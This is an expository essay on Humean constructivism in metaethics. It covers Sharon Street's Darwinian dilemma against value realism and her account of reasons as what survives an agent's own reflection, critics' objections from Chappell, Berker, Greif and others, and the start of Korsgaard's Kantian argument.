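# Humean constructivism and which values survive an agent's own reflection

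## Normative truth without a standard outside the agent

Humean constructivism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what value judgments are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Its defenders hold that an agent's reasons for acting follow from the agent's own values together with the facts, and that no further standard makes those values correct or incorrect. The view is named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who thought that reason finds the means to our ends but never supplies the ends. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, has done most to develop it. If she is right, a person who began with very different values would have very different reasons, and what people have reason to do depends largely on which of their values survive their own reflection.

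### Reasons, and what makes them reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, wanting or believing something. Everyday speech also uses "reason" for causes, so jealousy may be the reason someone slammed a door even if it doesn't justify doing so. The debate is about reasons that justify. Greif (2025) observes in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that many metaethicists treat this kind of reason as the basic normative notion, so that claims about what is good, just or obligatory can be translated into claims about reasons. On that assumption, a theory of reasons is also a theory of all value.

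Evaluative attitudes are the states in which a creature takes something to matter. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, includes among them desires, approval and disapproval, judgments about what one ought to do, and unreflective tendencies, such as an animal's sense that a threat to its young demands a response. Together, an agent's evaluative attitudes make up its practical standpoint.

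Plato's Socrates asked whether the gods love a pious act because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) asks a secular version of the question, which is whether I have reason to do something because my attitudes favour it, or my attitudes favour it because I have reason to do it. Normative realists hold that at least some normative truths are independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes, and antirealists deny this. Street's example is Hitler's depravity. It depends partly on his attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace. But realists think that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever stance anyone, including Hitler, takes on whether he was.

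Some antirealists are nihilists, who believe that there are no normative truths. Others believe that there are such truths and that they depend, at least in part, on what creatures value. Derek Parfit rejected this second position. According to the record of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a volume of replies by his critics, he held that nihilism follows if there are no objective normative truths. Street answers that normative truths that depend on what we value still leave plenty of room for error. A man may think that someone's belonging to another group is a reason to treat that person worse. If this judgment would not survive a comparison with everything else he values, he is wrong by his own standards.

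Realism and antirealism are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. A preference utilitarian thinks that the right act is the one that best serves everyone's preferences. Preferences are evaluative attitudes, so the definitions could make this view antirealist. Berker suggests that the view is realist if its principle is supposed to hold whatever anyone thinks of it. This stricter test is awkward for Street because it excludes David Lewis and Bernard Williams, whom she counts as fellow antirealists.

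### From Rawls to metaethical constructivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) recounts that the American political philosopher John Rawls brought the term "constructivism" into use in moral theory with his 1980 lectures on Kant. The underlying idea is older, and gambling offers a simple example. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the resulting distribution of money is fair, whoever ends up with it. The distribution is fair because the procedure was fair, and there is no separate test for the right distribution.

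Rawls applied constructivism to justice. He imagined trustees choosing principles for a society while knowing nothing that would distinguish the people they represent. He argued that they would choose equal basic rights and allow an inequality only where removing it would leave the worst-off members worse off. On his account, these principles are just because this procedure yields them. But withholding the information already expresses a value, roughly that the terms of social life should not favor people for their birth or talent, and the procedure does not justify that value to someone who rejects it.

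Restricted constructivists such as Rawls derive one group of normative truths, such as the principles of justice, from other normative judgments that they take for granted. In Greif's summary, Street objects that these starting judgments then rest on reasons nobody has constructed, so some other theory has to explain where those reasons come from. A realist could accept everything Rawls says about justice and give a realist account of other normative truths.

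Metaethical constructivists extend the treatment to every reason. In Street's 2008 formulation, the fact that X is a reason for agent A to do Y consists in the judgment that it is one withstanding scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, explains why this view differs from restricted constructivism in more than scope. The restricted theorist tests judgments against further judgments that must themselves be *correct*. The metaethical theorist does not require this correctness, because ultimately there are only the judgments the agent happens to have. Procedures matter less here than they did for Rawls, so Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defines constructivism by the practical standpoint from which truths follow.

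Kantian constructivists hold that valuing anything at all commits an agent to moral requirements, so every standpoint leads to the same core moral requirements. Humean constructivists deny this. They accept the consequence, as Walden states it, that someone who could coherently stay indifferent to other people's suffering would have no reason to ease it.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street's best-known argument for giving up an external standard begins from biology, and it is conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she supposes. People in almost every culture treat the fact that something would help them survive as a reason to do it. They also think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness calls for a kindness in return. The opposite judgments are logically possible, but a creature that made them would endanger itself and attack its young, so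 it would be unlikely to pass them on. Selection for survival and reproduction therefore explains why we do not find humans making them.

Street thinks that natural selection worked on wordless motivational pulls that we share with other animals. These pulls are older than judgments such as "one ought to help those who help one", which nobody inherits. Chimpanzees, for example, seem to feel a pull towards those who have fed or groomed them. Culture and reflection later produced full judgments, some based on these pulls and some opposed to them. The argument requires only that if the pulls had been very different, our considered judgments would have differed in loosely corresponding ways. Male lions kill cubs they did not father, and the mothers soon mate with them. If we had evolved in a similar way, we would be unlikely to think about infanticide as we do.

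The realist now has to explain how this history relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, selection has acted on our values as wind and tide act on a boat bound for Bermuda, and our values could match those truths only by luck. Since the range of possible value systems is enormous, most of our evaluative judgments would probably be false.

Street agrees that reflection, including centuries of moral argument, has changed our values a great deal, but she objects to the claim that it has corrected any original errors in them. To examine one value, a person has to hold others fixed and check that they are all consistent with one another and with the non-evaluative facts. The aim is reflective equilibrium, in which judgments about cases and general principles fit together. If the original values were mostly mistaken, so were the values used to check them.

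Suppose instead that there is a relation. The realist must then say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths, much as it favoured fast cheetahs (a comparison Parfit suggested to Street). Street calls this the tracking account and points out that, as a hypothesis about evolution, it must compete with others. Her rival, the adaptive link account, is that evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by making them act in useful ways. For example, a parent who judged that she should feed her child fed it, and the child lived. We can give this explanation without saying whether her judgment was true.

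Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler, since it does without a whole class of facts. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire helps an animal because fire burns, which is also why the dilemma does not undermine our beliefs about fires, but no one has explained how a truth about obligation that causes nothing could help or harm an animal. The account also explains more. It predicts the deep human tendency to favour insiders over outsiders, while a realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can hardly explain it by saying that we evolved to recognise normative truths.

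Some realists reply that moral insight, like astrophysics, might be a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes. Street doubts that such a specialized faculty could be an accident, any more than a fully developed eye could. A realist may say that general intelligence is enough, without a special faculty. But the point about reflection applies here too, because general intelligence needs evaluative premises to work on, and selection helped to supply them.

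Others identify evaluative facts with ordinary natural facts, which animals can track. But we rely on our existing evaluative judgments to find out which natural facts those are, so the same dilemma applies to those judgments. This part of the argument is still disputed. Street imagines two communities whose uses of "good" track different natural properties. According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson has answered that the case does not show that both communities fail to express mind-independent truths. The commentator agrees on that point but thinks the underlying problem concerns action more than truth or reference.

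Pain looks like the realist's best example, because it seems bad for the sufferer whatever anyone thinks. Street asks whether pain must be a sensation that the sufferer unreflectively wants to stop. If so, its badness depends partly on an evaluative attitude. If not, the realist has to say that a patient who enjoys the sensation because of a new drug still has reason to end it. The argument is effective against anyone who thinks badness is independent of all feeling, but many realists claim less than that. They can agree that dislike is part of pain and still hold that being in a state one dislikes is bad, whatever the sufferer or anyone else judges.

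### Chappell's reply

Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to tracking fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can defend one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false, so either way the dilemma gives them no new reason to doubt what they know. Richard Yetter Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, gives a more radical reply. He grants that many conflicting moral outlooks are internally coherent and that moral facts play no part in causing moral beliefs, but he denies that a belief's causal origin can ever, in itself, count against it.

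Street had compared the realist to someone who insists, with no independent evidence, on having won the New York lottery. Chappell finds the comparison faulty because we assign each ticket the same tiny chance based on how the draw works, and no draw settled whether pain is bad. Nothing obliges a person to begin by giving "pain is good" and "pain is bad" equal odds. He suggests that people could know moral truths by using a psychology that fits the normative facts, one that disposes them to want what is worth wanting and to draw the inferences worth drawing. They were lucky to acquire this psychology, but their knowledge would be undermined only if they were lucky each time they got an answer right. He adds that our trust in induction is in the same position. One can imagine a coherent being who takes every past sunrise as evidence against the next, and no neutral argument would persuade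 it otherwise.

This defence succeeds. Street set out to show that realism forces its holders into scepticism, and Chappell shows that they can reject scepticism without contradicting themselves. But a coherent admirer of torture could defend the opposite values in the same way, and Chappell offers no neutral test to separate the two, as he admits. His reply also doesn't explain why selected values overlap with true ones. He can say that social animals tend to evolve sympathy, and that sympathy is good, but on his view it is still luck that selection favoured the correct outlook. Constructivists would expect the overlap, because they hold that normative truths are a function of the values selection gave us. This counts in favour of antirealism but falls well short of refuting realism.

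Berker argues that Street's deeper challenge is the old problem of justifying our most basic faculties without relying on them, and that Humean constructivists face it as much as realists do. Street anticipated a similar objection in a note to her 2006 paper. She wrote that an alien with wholly different values could reach her metaethical view from the same considerations, so the view does not depend on specifically human values. But the alien would still need to share our standards for belief, and she concedes that this complicates her answer, since she thinks the dilemma extends to reasons for belief.

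Chappell also argues that constructivism contradicts itself. It implies that someone whose values, fully examined, support gratuitous torture ought to torture. Many realists believe that they ought not to torture even if they came to have such values. If that belief survives scrutiny from the realist's own standpoint, constructivism makes it true as well, which produces the contradiction. Street accepts that her view must therefore follow from every possible standpoint. Chappell infers that the realist's belief survives because realism is coherent. But a coherent belief can still fail when the realist considers it alongside everything else he accepts, including the facts about where his values came from. The objection therefore leaves Street with a heavy burden of proof, but does not show that she cannot meet it.

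### What the dilemma leaves open

Even if the dilemma is sound, it primarily concerns knowledge and does not show that there are no independent normative truths. A realist could still hold that such truths exist and admit that nearly all our values fail to match them. Street dismisses this as far-fetched because she thinks we plainly know some evaluative truths, for instance that breaking one's bones is bad. Together with that premise, the dilemma rules out an external standard. Nihilists reject the premise. They can accept the whole evolutionary account and hold that our judgments are never true, even though they were useful.

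Constructivism is one of several views that remain once realism and nihilism are rejected. Peter Railton identifies a person's own good with what that person would desire to desire under full information. Lewis ties value to what we are disposed to value, and Kantian constructivists appeal to what agency itself requires. According to Street, all of these views escape the dilemma in the same way, by treating evaluative truth as some function of the attitudes that evolution and culture gave us. The dilemma does not determine which function. In the 2006 paper, Street uses reflective equilibrium as an illustration and expressly declines to defend it. The claim that reasons consist in what withstands scrutiny from the agent's own standpoint needs a separate argument, and *Applications in Metaethics* contends that any such argument requires a substantive normative intuition, the kind of premise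 Street says her theory avoids.

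## How a reason follows from an agent's own values

Street makes that argument in two papers, *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) and her 2010 paper on what constructivism is. She begins with what it takes to value anything, and tries to derive truths about reasons from that without assuming that any particular thing is worth valuing. Her strongest critics accept this starting point but deny that it leads as far as she thinks.

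### The definition

On Street's 2008 definition, a reason for an agent A consists in a judgment withstanding scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other normative judgments. Once we know which judgments pass this test, we know everything about A's reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls the view subjectivist because it makes A's reasons depend on what A actually values.

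Whether an agent has a reason to do something depends on that agent's own values, even when someone else is speaking. Suppose a butcher and a vegetarian argue about whether their friend Tom has reason to give up meat. If each speaker's own values set the standard, both could be right, and they would not really disagree. Greif explains that Street avoids this by judging such claims from the standpoint of the person they are about. The butcher and the vegetarian are therefore arguing about what follows from Tom's values, so they cannot both be right.

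The word "other" in the definition also matters, because we test one of A's judgments by setting it aside and asking how it fares against the rest. In *Two Essays on Constructivism*, Sankaran (2014) stresses that no judgment is exempt from this test. A judgment that serves as a premise in one inquiry may itself be tested in a later one.

Street's simplest illustration involves two primitive creatures, each with a single conscious value. One values surviving and the other values dying. Neither value is correct or incorrect, since neither creature has a second value to test it against. If each comes across a poisonous plant, the creature that values survival has a reason not to eat it, even if it doesn't know the plant is poisonous, and the creature that values death has a reason to eat it.

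A value can therefore withstand scrutiny without anyone actually scrutinizing it. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, recall Street's comparison with baseball. A runner who slides into second base before the fielder catches the ball is safe because of what happened on the field and the rules of baseball. An ideal umpire would call him safe, but that is not why he is safe. In the same way, a person's reasons follow from her values and the facts, whether or not she thinks about them. Theories built on idealization instead base her reasons on the attitudes she would have under improved conditions.

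### Valuing and wanting

Street's 2006 list of evaluative attitudes was broad, and included desires and the unreflective tendencies of animals. Her constructivism relies on a narrower state, which she calls valuing. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Selim Berker's handout reconstructing her argument, she equates valuing a thing with judging it valuable and with judging that one has reason to promote it.

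*Constructivism about reasons part 3* (2010) retells a case used to separate valuing from desire. A man learns that his diseased leg will threaten his life unless a surgeon amputates it. He values his life, so he has reason to have the operation. His desires alone don't give this result, because he can want to live and also want to keep his leg, and there is nothing wrong with either desire even though he can't satisfy both. Valuing is more demanding. If he takes his life to be worth saving and knows that only surgery will save it, he necessarily sees something in favour of surgery, though he may still dread it and think there is a good deal to be said against it.

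Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons* (a handbook chapter that shares its title with Street's 2008 paper), reports that Street treats valuing as a distinct kind of mental state, neither a belief nor a desire. She denies that it is a belief because value judgments, unlike ordinary beliefs, motivate by their very nature. Berker thinks she would do better to call it an unusual kind of belief. Otherwise she has to deny either that value judgments can be knowledge or that knowing something involves believing it. Denying that value judgments can be knowledge would be especially awkward, since her case against normative scepticism depends on our plainly knowing some evaluative truths.

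The contrast with desire is also less sharp than the amputation case makes it look. *Constructivism about reasons part 3* takes Street to mean by "desire" little more than a conscious whim. Philosophers who base reasons on desires usually mean something more lasting, including settled concerns that a person has held for decades. Southwood observes that these familiar Humean theories come very close to meeting Street's definition, with the agent's desires and her beliefs about means as the standpoint. Street's view remains distinctive because she claims that valuing, unlike desire, has rules built into it, so that anyone who breaks them with full awareness is not valuing at all.

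### The journey to Rome

Street's main example is the rule about means and ends. A traveller says that she has conclusive reason, or reason enough to settle the matter, to be in Rome immediately, that flying is the only way to do it, and that she has no reason at all to fly. Street thinks the traveller cannot mean what she says, rather than that she has made a false judgment about her reasons. Just as a person with no children is not a parent, whatever he calls himself, a person who sincerely sees no reason to take the only means to an end does not really judge that she has conclusive reason to pursue it.

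Berker sets out in four steps how Street gets from here to a truth about reasons:

1. If someone judges that she has conclusive reason to be in Rome, judges that flying is the only way, and attends to both thoughts, then she judges that she has a reason to fly.
2. If she judges that she has conclusive reason to be in Rome, and flying is in fact the only way, then by her own lights she has a reason to fly, whether or not she knows about the flights.
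3. The judgment that she has a reason to fly therefore withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments.
4. She has a reason to fly.

The list starts with a fact about what people can think and ends with a fact about what someone has reason to do, dropping the condition that she knows how to reach her end. Street drops this condition because when you judge that you have reason to reach an end, you already judge that you have reason to take the means, "whatever those may be". Sankaran compares this to the case of a thirsty woman who has never heard of chemistry. She has reason to drink water, and water is H2O, so she has reason to drink H2O, although she might deny it if asked.

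We can understand this as either an implicit judgment or a commitment by the agent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* takes Street to be attributing an implicit judgment. That is natural enough when the means are obvious, but a medieval pilgrim with urgent business in Rome surely made no judgment, even implicitly, about a mountain track he had never heard of. More plausibly, he committed himself to taking whichever track would get him there. But a person can live up to a commitment or fail to, which already sounds normative, and Street wants to begin with nothing normative.

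Another difficulty is that the traveller's three thoughts are impossible only in combination, so she can escape by giving up any one of them. She can accept that she has a reason to fly, or she can stop thinking that she must be in Rome. A narrow-scope rule requires anyone who has an end and knows the only means to it to judge that she has reason to take that means. A wide-scope rule requires only that she not have the end and the belief about the means without the judgment. Southwood points out that nothing about flying follows from a wide-scope rule, so Street needs the narrow-scope one. But the philosopher John Broome has influentially argued that rules of this sort are wide-scope.

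Street can fairly reply that the traveller has a reason to fly as long as she judges that she must be in Rome, and that she no longer has that reason if she gives up the journey. We should expect this if reasons depend on the values people actually have. But the reply relies on Street's theory of reasons and does not follow from the impossibility of holding the three thoughts together.

Valuing has other rules besides this one. Nobody can judge, in full awareness, that a fact both is and is not a reason to do something. Someone who thinks that only facts about pleasure are reasons, and who knows that keeping a certain promise will bring no pleasure, cannot also judge that the promise gives her a reason. None of these rules mentions kindness, honesty or self-interest. Street wants them to have this little content because a rule with more would favour some people's values over others'.

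Even thin rules are hard to state. Greif reports Michael Bratman's observation that Street words the means-end rule in slightly different ways, sometimes in terms of conclusive reasons and sometimes in terms of reasons of any strength. Greif infers that the concept of valuing cannot be as definite as Street needs, because if it were, the correct wording would be obvious. This inference is a little hasty, since people can often use a concept well without being able to state its rules. But Street relies on our sense of what counts as valuing, and has nothing else to consult when that sense is unclear.

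### Being wrong about one's own reasons

Ann values counting blades of grass above everything else, and she sees no reason to buy a calculator. According to Street, she is wrong, because a calculator would help her add up the totals from previous days, and that gives her a reason to buy one whether she sees it or not. This conclusion depends only on what Ann values and what calculators do, not on whether we think counting grass is worthwhile.

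The Rome argument doesn't quite cover this example, because flying was the only way to reach Rome, whereas Ann could do her sums on paper. Schwartz and Velasco deal with this by supposing that she cannot count the grass without a calculator. If a calculator merely helps, Street needs the further principle that anyone who values an end is committed to seeing some reason for whatever would promote it. Such a principle is hard to formulate.

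Ann's mistake comes from missing a fact. Street thinks people can also be wrong about how much something matters to them. Her example is Alex, who enjoys smoking and also values his health. His view about how to trade one against the other may fail when he tests it. Perhaps he thinks he has strong reasons to complete certain projects in his seventies, which he can't do if he is ill or dead. In that case he is giving his future health too little weight by his own standards.

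Greif doubts that Street can call it a mistake if Alex listens to the whole argument, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. Alex may be underrating his health, or he may have come to care less about it, in which case he is not going against his values. Greif finds nothing in Street's theory that distinguishes the two cases.

But we have evidence besides Alex's smoking. His values have probably not changed if he still plans the work he means to do at seventy-five, still saves for it, and regrets each cigarette as soon as he has put it out, and they probably have if he no longer does any of these things. In some cases in between, nobody can tell, but that uncertainty does not show that changing a value is the same as failing to live up to it. Greif's objection does show that Street owes an account of what makes one value stronger than another, apart from what the person says and does,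 especially since she uses strength to settle conflicts.

### When values conflict

Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chili contains peanuts.

If conclusive reasons passed directly from ends to means, Beth would have conclusive reason to eat the chili and conclusive reason not to, which is a contradiction. The Rome argument avoids this because its conclusion is only that the traveller has *a* reason to fly, and Beth can have some reason to eat the chili and some reason not to without contradiction. But people usually want to know what to do, all things considered, so Street needs a way to decide between the two.

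Her rule is that the judgment that is more deeply the agent's own prevails. A judgment is more deeply the agent's own the more strongly she holds it and the closer it lies to the centre of her web of judgments. Beth's concern for a long life supports many of her other judgments about what she has reason to do, and they support it in turn. Very little depends on her having the chili. So she has conclusive reason not to eat it.

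That verdict is uncontroversial, but Beth's case is easy. She presumably thinks she should eat the chili because she believes it is a harmless lunch, and her judgment loses most of its support once we correct that belief. The rule matters more when an agent would keep both judgments after learning all the facts, as may be true of a smoker who knows exactly what cigarettes do.

Street says that she is not expressing any value of her own when she gives priority to Beth's deeper judgment, because the question is only about Beth's reasons, and Beth is, in an important sense, to be identified with what she values most strongly and centrally. Berker replies that even if this is the right view of who Beth is, it takes a further normative judgment to say that who she is determines what she has reason to do.

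Greif applies Street's own test by asking whether someone who broke the rule would still count as valuing anything. He imagines Joe, who cares more about living a long time than about the pleasure of smoking. Joe still reasons from that pleasure to the conclusion that he has no need to live longer. He reasons badly, but he still values both things. If breaking the rule meant no longer valuing anything, nobody could ever underrate one of their own values, but Street wants to say that people underrate their values all the time.

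Greif is right about this. A traveller who sees no reason to take the only route to Rome is hard to make sense of, but people like Joe are familiar. So the priority of deep judgments is not part of what valuing is, and Street has to defend it with her claim about what a person should be identified with. Someone might instead think that a person's real self appears more in a single overwhelming passion than in many settled opinions.

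An agent's strongest values may also not be her most central ones. Greif describes a woman who hides that she is a lesbian. Her sexuality is a strong element in her outlook, but it conflicts with a fear of rejection, her religion and a moral condemnation of homosexuality, each of which is somewhat weaker. If only strength matters and we compare the items singly, her sexuality outweighs each of the others. If connections count for more, the others may together outweigh it, although she may well have absorbed them from the people whose rejection she fears. Street's rule mentions both strength and centrality but doesn't specify how to combine them, so it is unclear whether the rule gives a single result.

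Berker points out that under this rule a judgment's own strength helps decide whether it survives, so Street can no longer define a reason by what survives the test of the agent's *other* judgments. And if we settle conflicts by weighing one judgment against another, it is misleading to say that the agent's standpoint *entails* the answer. He expects the theory to need further rules, for instance for conflicts among three or more judgments.

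### Berker's objection

Berker's main objection is to the last step of the Rome argument, which infers that the traveller has a reason to fly from the claim that she has one by her own lights. He tests this step by applying the same argument to judgments about someone else. Suppose Carla judges that Dev has conclusive reason to be in Rome, and he can get there only by flying. If Carla knows that he can get there only by flying and thinks about it, she must judge that he has a reason to fly. If she doesn't know, he still has a reason to fly by her lights. The judgment that he has this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of Carla's other judgments. But none of this gives Dev a reason to fly, since he may have no reason to be in Rome.

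Every step before the conclusion is as true of Carla's judgment as of the traveller's. If the conclusion follows from the concept of judging in one case, it follows in the other. So the concept of judging cannot establish that what the traveller has reason to do by her own lights is what she has reason to do. Berker concludes that Street is relying on a substantive normative assumption, roughly that people's judgments about their own reasons determine what those reasons are. He does not say that the assumption is false. Street denies bringing in a value, such as prudence or kindness, but he thinks that denial answers a different charge from his.

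Street said in her 2010 paper that she was only describing what valuing is, and that she relied on nothing except our sense of what is recognizably a case of it. Her 2008 remark about Beth also offers the start of a reply to the case of Carla and Dev. We are asking about Dev's reasons, and Carla's judgments are not part of who Dev is. This explains why Carla's opinion does not bind him, but only if we already accept that a person's own judgments create their reasons. Someone who thinks Dev's reasons depend on what would be good for him will not accept that, and may still understand what valuing is.

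A defender of Street could keep the theory without the derivation. The last step would then apply Street's definition of a reason, which could be defended as the best account of what reasons are, partly on the strength of the Darwinian argument against its realist rivals. Many good theories are supported this way, but Street would have to give up her claim to need no normative premises. The Darwinian argument does not show that each agent's own attitudes have sole authority over her reasons. That requires a normative judgment, which other antirealists may not share.

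### Agents who contradict themselves

Critics have long complained that constructivism gives some people too many reasons and others too few. On this view, a perfectly consistent torturer would have reason to torture, and someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child would have none. In both cases the agent's judgments are consistent, and critics object to their content. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* presents a new problem, about an agent whose judgments are inconsistent.

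A customer in a café judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. She knows she cannot have both, yet she endorses both judgments rather than wavering between them. Street has to say that anyone this confused has not genuinely made either judgment. But then neither judgment can give her a reason, so it seems she has no reason to order either dish, although both are tasty, filling and cheap.

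Street's rule about depth does not help, because the customer holds the two verdicts about equally strongly and little else depends on either. Her earlier judgment that she ought to have some lunch gives her only a reason to have the soup or the salad. That judgment is coherent and commits her to the necessary means to lunch, but the soup is not necessary, since the salad would also do.

To get a reason for the soup itself, Street would have to extend the means-end rule to cover anything that is *enough* to achieve the end. But killing oneself is enough to end hunger. Some philosophers accept that a hungry person therefore has a reason to kill herself, and say that this sounds false only because the reason is too slight to mention. Street can't easily accept this, because most people judge that they have no reason at all to kill themselves. That is among their deepest judgments, so by her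 own rule it should defeat a trivial one about lunch.

She might make an exception for means that the agent judges she has no reason to take. But if the exception applies here, it is hard to see why it would not also apply when there is only one means. A traveller who can only reach Rome by flying, but who has not realised this and sees no reason to fly, would then lose her reason to be in Rome.

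The café problem is less serious for ordinary people than it first appears, because it requires a customer who recognises that the soup is tasty and filling but takes neither fact to count in its favour. Nearly everyone who orders lunch values a pleasant meal, and that value remains when the two verdicts cancel out. Street lacks a principle to connect this value with the soup, the same principle about helpful means that she needed for Ann's calculator. If a customer really values neither taste nor nourishment, perhaps we should expect her to have no more than a reason to have one dish or the other.

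### From judging to reasoning

Many of these troubles arise because Street wants every rule to come from the concept of valuing. Southwood proposes to put reasoning at the centre of constructivism instead. On Southwood's account, constructivists begin with standards of correct reasoning and use them to explain what reasons there are, whereas we would normally say that people reason correctly when they respond to reasons that were there already. The standards might be requirements of coherence, rules for deliberating, or norms with moral content, and they do not have to be part of what valuing is.

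Southwood argues that his definition describes the constructivist family better than Street's does. David Gauthier derives morality from principles that it would serve each person's desires to adopt. Unlike Street, he begins with desires rather than values, and he needs many people's standpoints rather than one. Rawls also differs from Street, because he does not claim that the rules he reasons by are built into valuing. Southwood's definition includes both Gauthier and Rawls. It also separates constructivists from philosophers who are concerned with reasoning only as a way for people to get what they really want.

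This improves the classification but does not solve Street's own problem. She wants to explain every reason, so she cannot appeal to standards that are truths about reasons, yet she still has to say where the standards get their authority. R. Jay Wallace has argued that constructivists have three possible answers, which Schwartz and Velasco take up. If the standards of reasoning come from each agent's values, what follows from what will vary from person to person. If they are normative truths that nobody constructed, constructivism is realist at its foundation. If they are not normative at all, it is unclear why anyone should obey them.

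Schwartz and Velasco defend the last answer by making a small correction to the story of Ann. Suppose she learns what calculators can do and decides to get one. She has been thinking about grass and calculators, not about herself or her reasons. She concludes *to buy a calculator*, which is a plan. "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" is a statement about her, not the conclusion of her reasoning, so Street cannot say that this statement follows from within Ann's standpoint.

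Street might say that Ann's reason follows from a philosophical account of valuing together with the facts about Ann's psychology. She suggests something like this in a footnote about Ben, who loves collecting stamps. But then the reasoning is entirely theoretical, and we lose the constructivist idea that reasons come from practical deliberation.

Schwartz and Velasco therefore propose that "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is true if and only if the plan *to buy a calculator* follows from Ann's attitudes, which they treat as a set of plans and beliefs. A plan follows from the set if Ann carries it out in every possible world where her beliefs are true and she carries out the plans she already has. If she plans to count the grass, and believes that she can buy a calculator and must buy one to do the counting, then she buys one in every such world.

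This lets them answer Wallace. Whether one plan follows from others is a question of logic, not a normative question. Someone who ignores the necessary means to her end violates only the particular norm that she ought to buy a calculator or catch the plane. She does not need a further principle that she ought to obey the rules of reasoning. Schwartz and Velasco compare this to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, which shows that we would never reach a conclusion if we had to add every rule of inference as another premise.

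The proposal also helps with a regress that Dale Dorsey found in Street's theory. In Sankaran's example, the judgment that he ought to pet his dog is true because it withstands scrutiny. If the claim that it withstands scrutiny is true only because that claim also withstands scrutiny, the explanation never ends. Sankaran's own solution is that a community's practices determine what a person's judgments commit her to, which gives other people a role they don't have in Street's theory. Schwartz and Velasco can stop the regress at once, because they treat it as a plain fact that one plan follows from others.

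They also clarify what we are doing when we tell people what they ought to do. If I say that Ann ought to buy a calculator, I describe what follows from her attitudes, without taking a stand on whether counting grass is a good way to spend one's life.

This definition includes Ann's beliefs even if they are false and leaves out facts she does not know, so it loses something Street cared about. If the traveller has not heard that flying is the only way to Rome, there is a possible world where all her beliefs are true and she gets there by train, so it does not follow that she ought to fly. If Beth is certain that peanuts are harmless to her, the definition may even imply that she ought to eat the chili. The obvious remedy is to replace the agent's beliefs with the relevant facts.

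Contradictory plans cause more trouble. The café customer cannot carry out both a plan to have only the soup and a plan to have only the salad in any possible world. Any claim about what she does in every world where she carries out both is therefore trivially true. By the strict definition, then, she ought to do anything at all, whether that is ordering the soup or setting fire to the café.

Schwartz and Velasco offer a looser definition for everyday cases, on which a person ought to do whatever is common to all the options that rank highest by her values. In their example, someone wants to get to Amarillo. He could walk, hitchhike or take the bus, but driving is safest and most convenient, so he ought to drive. When two options tie, he ought to take one or the other, which is also sensible advice for the café customer.

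Schwartz and Velasco set an even weaker condition for having a reason to do something than for its being what one ought to do. On their account, I have a reason to do anything that makes something I value more likely. This gives Ann a reason to buy a calculator even if she could manage without one, and it gives the customer a reason for each dish. It also gives a hungry person a reason to kill herself if she values ending her hunger, a result that is a difficulty for Street but not for Schwartz and Velasco. They also hold that whether I have a reason does not depend on whether I think I have one.

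The ranking plays much the same role as Street's rule about depth, and it raises the same question. Schwartz and Velasco suggest we might rank options by how many of a person's strong values they satisfy. They insist that some rough ranking is implicit in deliberation and that it does not depend on the values it ranks. But an agent whose values conflict could also rank her options by how central those values are, or refuse to trade her strongest value for any number of others. Each method would give her different reasons. There is no logical ground for preferring one of them, and a person who used any of them would still count as valuing things.

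## Whether being an agent already commits one to morality

Kantian constructivists argue that valuing anything at all commits an agent to morality. If they are right, every agent who reflected well enough would reach the same basic moral requirements, and an agent's starting values would matter much less than Street supposes.

Street has no direct proof that Kantians are wrong. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), she writes that the obvious way to argue for the Humean view, and perhaps the only way, is to show why the best Kantian arguments fail. She examines the argument that Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher, developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

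### Korsgaard's argument

A thirsty animal that sees water will drink, but a thirsty person can also notice her desire and ask whether to act on it. She then has to decide whether the desire gives her a reason. Korsgaard thinks "reason" refers to passing this test, so a desire is a reason if the agent endorses it on reflection.

The agent needs some principle for deciding, and Korsgaard thinks it comes from her sense of who she is. A practical identity is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Someone might be a mother, a Catholic and a psychiatrist. Each identity gives her reasons and rules some actions out, so that as a psychiatrist she does not repeat what her patients tell her. But a person could also see herself only as the steward of her own interests, and then she would be an egoist. Korsgaard therefore needs further premises to reach morality:

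1. A reflective agent can act on a desire only if she takes it to give her a reason.
2. She can find reasons only if she has some practical identity.
3. Most practical identities are contingent, since she might have had a different family or religion. She can go on treating hers as a source of reasons only if she thinks it matters that she has some identity to live by.
4. This can matter only because she is human, in the sense of being a reflective creature who needs such an identity in order to act. If she takes anything to be a reason, she must therefore value her own humanity.
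5. Reasons are public, so she cannot treat her own humanity as a source of reasons without treating other people's humanity in the same way.

It follows that every agent must value humanity in everyone, which Korsgaard takes to be the basis of morality.

She illustrates the third premise with a critic of liberalism who urges people to stay loyal to their own communities because human lives are meaningless without such ties. His reason comes from a concern for all human beings rather than from his own community, so he already values something more general than the ties he is defending.

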